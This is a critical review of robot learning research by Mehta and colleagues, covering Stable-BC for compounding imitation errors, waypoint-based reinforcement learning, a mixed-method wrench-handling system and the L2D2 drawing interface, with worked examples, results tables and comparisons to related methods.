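For example, a paddle that follows the puck along a line with velocity $2(y - x)$, where $x$ is the paddle's position and $y$ is the puck's, has $A_1 = -2$ and $A_2 = 2$. If the paddle starts with no error and the puck stays within 10 centimeters of its demonstrated position, the paddle's error never exceeds 10 centimeters. The printed bound gives 64 centimeters after one second and about 2.2 kilometers after five. The norm $\lVert A_1\rVert$ is 2 whether $A_1$ is −2 or +2, so the formula loses the sign that makes the system stable. It also omits the robot's starting error, which takes time to fade.

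A different calculation supports the underlying claim. If errors under $A_1$ alone decay at least as fast as $Me^{-ct}$, for some constant $M$ and positive rate $c$, the later error caused by the environment stays below $M\lVert A_2\rVert\varepsilon/c$. For the paddle, this bound gives the correct 10 centimeters.

The example also shows the method's central conflict, which is that the penalty on $A_2$ discourages useful movement. When the puck arrives 10 centimeters to the left, the paddle should be 10 centimeters to the left, but the analysis counts this movement as error. With $A_2$ at zero, the robot would not respond to the puck at all. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and leave the designer to balance imitation against the two penalties.

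### From simulated driving to air hockey

In simulation, a car learned to cross an intersection without a model of the other driver. It performed better with Stable-BC than with behavior cloning or CCIL, a method that generates extra training data, including when the other driver ignored it and when it started from unfamiliar positions. Adding CCIL's data to Stable-BC made almost no difference. A simulated quadrotor with a full model of its motion flew past seven fixed obstacles while random noise disturbed its actions. It needed fewer demonstrations with Stable-BC than with behavior cloning or DART, which disturbs the expert during teaching to record recoveries. Stable-BC kept its advantage when Mehta later moved the obstacles between flights.

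In the air hockey experiment, ten people from Virginia Tech remotely controlled a Franka arm. After two minutes of practice, each spent about two and a half minutes hitting the puck against the far side of the table, which produced around 3,000 state-action pairs per person. An overhead camera tracked the puck 20 times a second. The policy received the paddle's position and the puck's current and previous positions, and set the paddle's velocity. Because the robot had no model of the puck, the researchers used the weaker version of Stable-BC.

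They kept each person's data separate and trained policies on 15, 60 or 120 seconds of it. They tested each policy in ten trials, in which an experimenter pushed the puck towards the robot and counted consecutive successful hits, up to 25.

| Training data | Consecutive hits | Changes of direction per hit |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 60 and 120 seconds from one person | Significantly more with Stable-BC | Significantly fewer with Stable-BC |
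| 1,200 seconds, all ten people combined | Similar | Significantly fewer with Stable-BC |

Stable-BC performed only marginally worse with two minutes of data than with 20. It therefore saved teaching time, but it did not improve play once data were plentiful. If both methods were close to the cap of 25 hits, the cap could have hidden a remaining difference.

The paddle may have moved more smoothly because it was returning steadily to familiar states, or because the penalty on $A_2$ made it less sensitive to small jumps in the camera's estimate of the puck. Mehta and colleagues did not test the two penalties separately. On the real robot, they compared Stable-BC only with plain cloning.

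### Other ways to control compounding errors

Later theory supports the concern behind Stable-BC. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that cloning errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task, even in systems that look harmless. In one experiment, a system that was stable on its own eventually did better with no control than with any of the learned policies.

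The same paper shows that plain cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data are spread widely enough, which favors the data-based remedies that Stable-BC was meant to make unnecessary. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues analyze two of these remedies in *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2026). One is to predict a short sequence of actions and carry it out without checking the state in between. An earlier version, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), explains that this itself encourages stability. The other is to add noise to the expert's actions so that the recordings include recoveries. The evidence that Stable-BC can do without extra data comes from two simulations. It did better than CCIL in the driving task and better than DART, which also adds noise to the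 expert's actions, in the quadrotor task.

Another approach limits how sharply a policy can react to changes in its input. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this limit everywhere and derives a certificate of robustness to bounded disturbances. But on the line, the cap restricts only the size of the slope, so it allows +2 whenever it allows −2, although one closes the gap and the other widens it.

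In *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, a study from Losey's lab and the University of Texas at Austin, Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested two penalties on the size of a policy's reactions. In a simulated reaching task with irrelevant measurements mixed into the state, both did worse than plain cloning, however many irrelevant measurements there were. The comparison did not include Stable-BC, but the result is indirect evidence against its penalty on $A_2$, which also shrinks the policy's reactions one state at a time. It is less informative about the eigenvalue penalty.

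Their own method, InneR, encourages a policy to ignore the same things at similar moments in a task. If a banana's position doesn't matter while the arm closes a coffee machine, the policy should ignore the banana throughout that motion but still respond if the machine moves. On a real arm, InneR raised the average success rate over three tasks from 18% to 57% for a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise. It used no additional data, but training took 5 to 6.5 times as long in a simulated test.

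All these methods reduce the damage from unfamiliar situations, but they do not correct bad teaching. A robot that returns to demonstrated states will also repeat the demonstrator's mistakes. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) address that problem for robots that learn from a fixed set of imperfect demonstrations.

Covariate shift also matters for large pretrained robot models. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, and *HyperVLA* (2025) notes that developers usually train them by behavior cloning on large collections of demonstrations. Stable-BC's only test with images used 21-by-21-pixel images compressed to ten numbers. Christie and colleagues gave their policies measured states instead of images, so neither set of experiments covers vision-language-action models.

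## Teaching manipulation with waypoints, mixed methods and drawings, 2024–2025

StROL and Stable-BC help a robot make better use of flawed or scarce teaching. In two other projects from 2024, Mehta broke tasks into parts that are easier to learn. L2D2 addresses the effort people spend producing demonstrations, much of which goes into putting objects back on a table.

### Learning one waypoint at a time

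A robot arm learning to open a drawer through reinforcement learning might choose a small movement at each of 100 timesteps. If the attempt fails, it is hard to tell which choices were at fault. But the task has only a few stages: reaching the handle, gripping it and pulling. In *Waypoint-Based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, Mehta, Habibian and Losey (2024) had the robot choose only waypoints, the arm positions where such stages end, and left the motion between them to an ordinary controller.

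They treat each waypoint as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to balance trying new ones against playing the best so far. Here, each possible waypoint is a machine, and the payout is the reward for the resulting motion. Ten neural networks predict that reward. On each attempt, the robot picks a network at random, moves to the waypoint for which that network predicts the highest reward, and retrains all ten on the result. Because the networks' predictions differ, the robot tries different places. After a fixed number of attempts, it freezes the networks and starts on the next waypoint. The networks take the drawer's starting position as an input, so the first waypoint can still change with that position.

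Mehta and colleagues support this approach by comparing lower bounds on regret, added up over $K$ attempts:

$$\text{waypoints: } \sqrt{K\,T\,|S_R|} \qquad\qquad \text{small actions: } \sqrt{K\,H^2\,|S|\,|A|}$$

$T$ is the number of waypoints and $H$ is the number of timesteps. $|S_R|$, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of possible robot states, world states and actions. With 2 waypoints, 100 timesteps, 1,000 robot states, 10,000 world states and 6 actions, the waypoint bound is about 550 times lower.

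That exaggerates the advantage. The standard bandit bound assumes a reward of at most 1 per attempt, while the other bound assumes at most 1 per timestep, or 100 per attempt. With rewards on the same scale, the ratio is about 5.5. Both figures describe the best that any algorithm could do, and the paper does not prove that its own algorithm comes close.

In simulation, a Franka arm learned six standard tasks with two waypoints each. The best baseline on every task was soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that chooses small movements.

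| Task | Average reward with waypoints | Average reward with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 68.8 | 44.3 |
| Stack two blocks | 70.4 | 12.2 |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 190.1 | 9.5 |
| Sort objects into containers | 89.2 | 6.7 |
| Pull a door open | 63.0 | 9.8 |
| Turn a latch and open a door | 48.7 | 15.9 |

Using waypoints was not enough by itself. When Mehta and colleagues changed SAC and another standard algorithm to choose waypoints, neither averaged more than 1.7 on any task. The researchers suspect SAC struggled because it was adjusting both waypoints at once and couldn't attribute a change in reward to either one.

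On a real robot arm, the waypoint method lifted a block in 16 of 20 trials and at least partly opened a drawer in all 20. SAC completed neither task with the training it received. Such algorithms often need thousands to millions of attempts, so these results are evidence that the waypoint method learns faster, but only weak evidence of how well SAC would do with more training.

The method also depends on a reward that rises at each stage. If the arm has to approach a handle from above but the reward measures only distance to the handle, the robot will learn to go straight to it. Whoever writes the reward therefore does some of the teaching, as the researchers did when they raised the rewards for completing stages in three of the six simulated tasks.

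### A different method for each stage

During his internship at Honda, Mehta worked on a longer task and used a different method for each part. In *On the Feasibility of A Mixed-Method Approach*, Mehta and Soltani Zarrin (2024) wanted a four-fingered hand to reach for a wrench, pick it up, turn it within its grip and carry it to where it was needed.

| Stage | Method | Reason for the choice | Simulated result against standard reinforcement learning |
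|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching and carrying | Model-based control, which computes a path from a known model | The motion involves no complicated contact | 100% against 36% success at reaching |
| Grasping | Imitation learning from teleoperated demonstrations | Contact is hard to model, but an expert can show a good grasp | Both always lifted the tool; imitation earned more reward and kept it upright |
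| Turning the tool in the hand | Reinforcement learning guided by a teacher policy | The hand blocks the demonstrator's view, so good examples are hard to give | Higher reward |

The teacher policy in the last row is a program trained in simulation using information a real robot can't easily get, such as precise contact forces. The student policy receives only the positions of the hand and tool, the goal, and whether each touch sensor detects contact. It starts from 25 real demonstrations and then practices in simulation, where it loses reward for departing from the teacher's actions. Handwritten rules switch between stages. For example, the hand starts to grasp when it is within 2 centimeters of the tool.

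The combined system completed the whole task in all 25 simulated runs. A version trained only with reinforcement learning never finished it and often got stuck after reaching. On a real hand mounted on a Sawyer arm, the combined system succeeded in 10 of 12 trials (83%). Mehta and Soltani Zarrin counted a real trial as successful if the robot picked up the tool and carried it to within 2 centimeters of a target. Their criterion did not include the tool's orientation, so this result does not measure how reliably the real hand could turn a wrench.

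### Why a drawing leaves out depth

Grasping in the Honda study still relied on an expert steering the hand. Demonstrations are especially tedious when objects can be anywhere. A robot learning to scoop cereal, for example, needs examples with the bowl in many places, and somebody has to move the bowl between them. With L2D2, Mehta and colleagues let people draw most of those examples on pictures of the scene, but a flat drawing doesn't fully specify the robot's three-dimensional path.

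A camera places a point on the image according to

$$p = \left(\frac{f x}{z},\ \frac{f y}{z}\right)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the point's sideways and vertical distances from the center of the view, $z$ is its distance from the camera, and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Suppose $f$ is 500. A gripper 10 centimeters to the right and 1 meter away appears 50 pixels right of center. A gripper 20 centimeters to the right and 2 meters away appears at the same pixel. A line drawn through that pixel fits both positions and everything between them. A depth camera wouldn't help, because it measures the distance to whatever is already in the scene, and the person is drawing a path the gripper has not yet taken.

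L2D2 first looks for the camera position that loses the least information, measured as

$$I_{\text{loss}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(y)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

A camera loses the share of the variation in the arm's position that lies along its line of sight. For an arm that moves evenly through a box 80 centimeters wide, 60 deep and 30 high, a camera at the side loses 59%, one in front loses 33%, and one overhead loses 8%. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the best camera direction for a workspace of any shape.

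The measure does not account for which direction matters to the task. The overhead camera loses only 8% in this example, but someone using its image to show a block being lifted straight up would have almost nothing to draw.

A neural network then converts pixels into 3D positions. It trains on positions sampled from the workspace and the matching pixels, computed with the camera equation, so this step needs no human demonstrations. The network cannot recover the missing depth. Training minimizes squared error, so the output with the lowest error for an ambiguous pixel is the average of the positions that could have produced it. If the two gripper positions above were equally common and the only possibilities, the network would place the gripper 15 centimeters to the right and 1.5 meters away, which matches neither position.

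### From pictures to a policy

To make new scenes, the user names the relevant objects, such as "red block". A vision-language model finds each object in the photograph, and the program moves it to a random place in the image and fills in the gap. The user then draws a path from the gripper on a touchscreen and marks where the gripper should open or close. Three sliders set the gripper's rotation, with a 3D preview. The program rearranges the objects in the image for the next drawing, so nobody has to move the real ones.

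The program converts each line into a series of positions and treats the step from one to the next as the robot's action. The drawing doesn't show how objects move, so the program assumes that an object near the gripper moves with it once the gripper closes. Behavior cloning is then used to train a first policy. Every grasp in this data succeeds, so the robot has no examples of what to do after a missed grasp.

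A few physical examples fill some of these gaps. The person can correct the robot as it tries the task or provide new demonstrations by teleoperation. L2D2 uses this data twice:

1. It retrains the pixel-to-position network on places the arm actually visited, then converts all the old drawings again. If scooping always happens close to the table, the network can learn to place those pixels near the table.
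2. It retrains the policy on the improved drawings and then on the physical data. Training on both together would let the more numerous drawings drown out the physical examples, which might show a person trying a grasp again after it fails.

The network still gives only one position per pixel, so with a camera angled down, it can't distinguish a gripper above a block from one on the table behind the block.

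### Tests of L2D2

Mehta and colleagues compared L2D2 on a UR10 arm with joystick teleoperation and two other drawing methods. In RT-Trajectory, users draw on one image and type in heights for key points. In Sketch-to-Skill, users draw the same path on images from two cameras. Mehta and colleagues used 160 additional demonstrations to train each of these methods to convert drawings to motion.

The researchers tested each policy ten times with objects in different positions and gave partial credit, such as 50% for reaching a block but failing to lift it.

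| Task | Teachers | Training data for L2D2 | Success against teleoperation | Success against the other drawing methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | Experts | 50 drawings, 10 physical demonstrations | No significant difference | Significantly higher than both |
| Push a bowl to the center | Experts | 50 drawings, 10 physical demonstrations | No significant difference | Significantly higher than Sketch-to-Skill only |
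| Scoop from a bowl | 12 participants | 48 drawings, 12 physical demonstrations | No significant difference | Significantly higher than both |
| Pick up a block and drop it in a bin | 12 participants | 48 drawings, 12 physical demonstrations | No significant difference | Significantly higher than both |
| Push a bowl, then place a can beside it | Experts | 100 drawings, 25 physical demonstrations | No significant difference | Not compared |

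The teleoperation policies were trained on the same total number of demonstrations, all of them physical. A moderate difference can easily go undetected in ten trials, so these results don't establish that drawing is equally good. The statistics reported for the longest task also contradict each other. With 18 degrees of freedom, the $t$ of 11.37 would mean a very large difference, but the $p$ of 0.441 corresponds to a $t$ of about 0.79. The researchers describe performance as similar, which fits the $p$-value.

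On both short tasks taught by experts, L2D2 did significantly better than a version trained only on drawings. Compared with a policy trained only on the ten physical demonstrations, it did significantly better at lifting, where the object's position varied more, but not at pushing. So the drawings seem most useful when the robot must handle many starting positions.

The savings in time are clearer. Experts spent about half as long teaching with L2D2 as with teleoperation. Participants in the user study spent less than 75% as long as with teleoperation, saving about 20 minutes per 100 demonstrations. They said L2D2 took significantly less effort than every other method, probably because they didn't have to rearrange the table for each drawing, and found it about as easy and intuitive as teleoperation. Eight of the 12 preferred drawing to teleoperation, and 11 preferred L2D2 to the other drawing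 methods.

All 12 participants came from the Virginia Tech community. Ten had worked with robots before, but none had used a drawing interface. After five minutes of practice with each method, they gave five demonstrations per task. The researchers trained the policies on everyone's combined data, so the study does not show that one person could teach the robot with four drawings and a single physical demonstration.

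The comparison with other drawing methods also has weaknesses. Neither of the other methods let people specify the gripper's rotation, which scooping requires. Participants struggled to judge heights for RT-Trajectory, and their two drawings for Sketch-to-Skill often didn't line up. These are real problems with the interfaces, but Mehta and colleagues had also simplified RT-Trajectory.

Some tasks are difficult to draw. In a long sequence, a person may lose track of what the robot is holding, because the picture does not change as they draw. A drawing also can't fully show how silverware shifts when the robot pushes the plate beneath it. Soft objects that change shape would need more physical demonstrations. Mehta suggests generating intermediate pictures as the task progresses.

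### Other ways to sketch, show or tell

*Sketch-to-Skill* (Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses drawings as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Its robot reached about 96% of the performance of a version that started from high-quality teleoperated demonstrations. Mehta and colleagues describe no reinforcement learning stage in their version of the method, so its poor results in their tests are stronger evidence about the two-camera drawings than about the full system. In principle, two views solve the depth problem if people can draw the same path in both.

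A system can also learn depth from examples of what people mean by their sketches. In *SketchPlan*, Norelius, Feldman and Schwager (2026) trained a system on human-labeled and automatically labeled data to turn sketches into 3D drone flights. It succeeded in every real-world test with low or medium clutter, but in only 40% of tests in unfamiliar, highly cluttered spaces.

A drawing can also direct a robot that has already been trained. With *MolmoAct* (2025), a user draws up to four connected line segments on the camera image, and a large pretrained model follows them. The paper calls these traces unambiguous, but that is true only on the image, and the model still has to infer depth. The user has to draw again to steer a new attempt, whereas L2D2 uses drawings to train a policy that then runs without them.

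Language takes even less effort than drawing, but it is often imprecise about space. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan and colleagues (2024) gave robots rough drawings of the desired final scene. The robots did about as well with drawings as with written instructions in simple settings, and better with drawings when the instructions were ambiguous. L2D2 uses language only to name objects, for which a word or two is usually enough.

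Video lets people demonstrate with their own hands, but they still have to perform the task and reset the scene, and the recording contains no robot actions to copy. *ImMimic* (2025) uses mapping and interpolation to help robots learn from human videos. Choosing between these approaches is difficult because researchers test them on different robots and tasks. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), which studies AI agents that write tools for robots, notes that published results give no common ranking of teaching interfaces by precision or ease of use.
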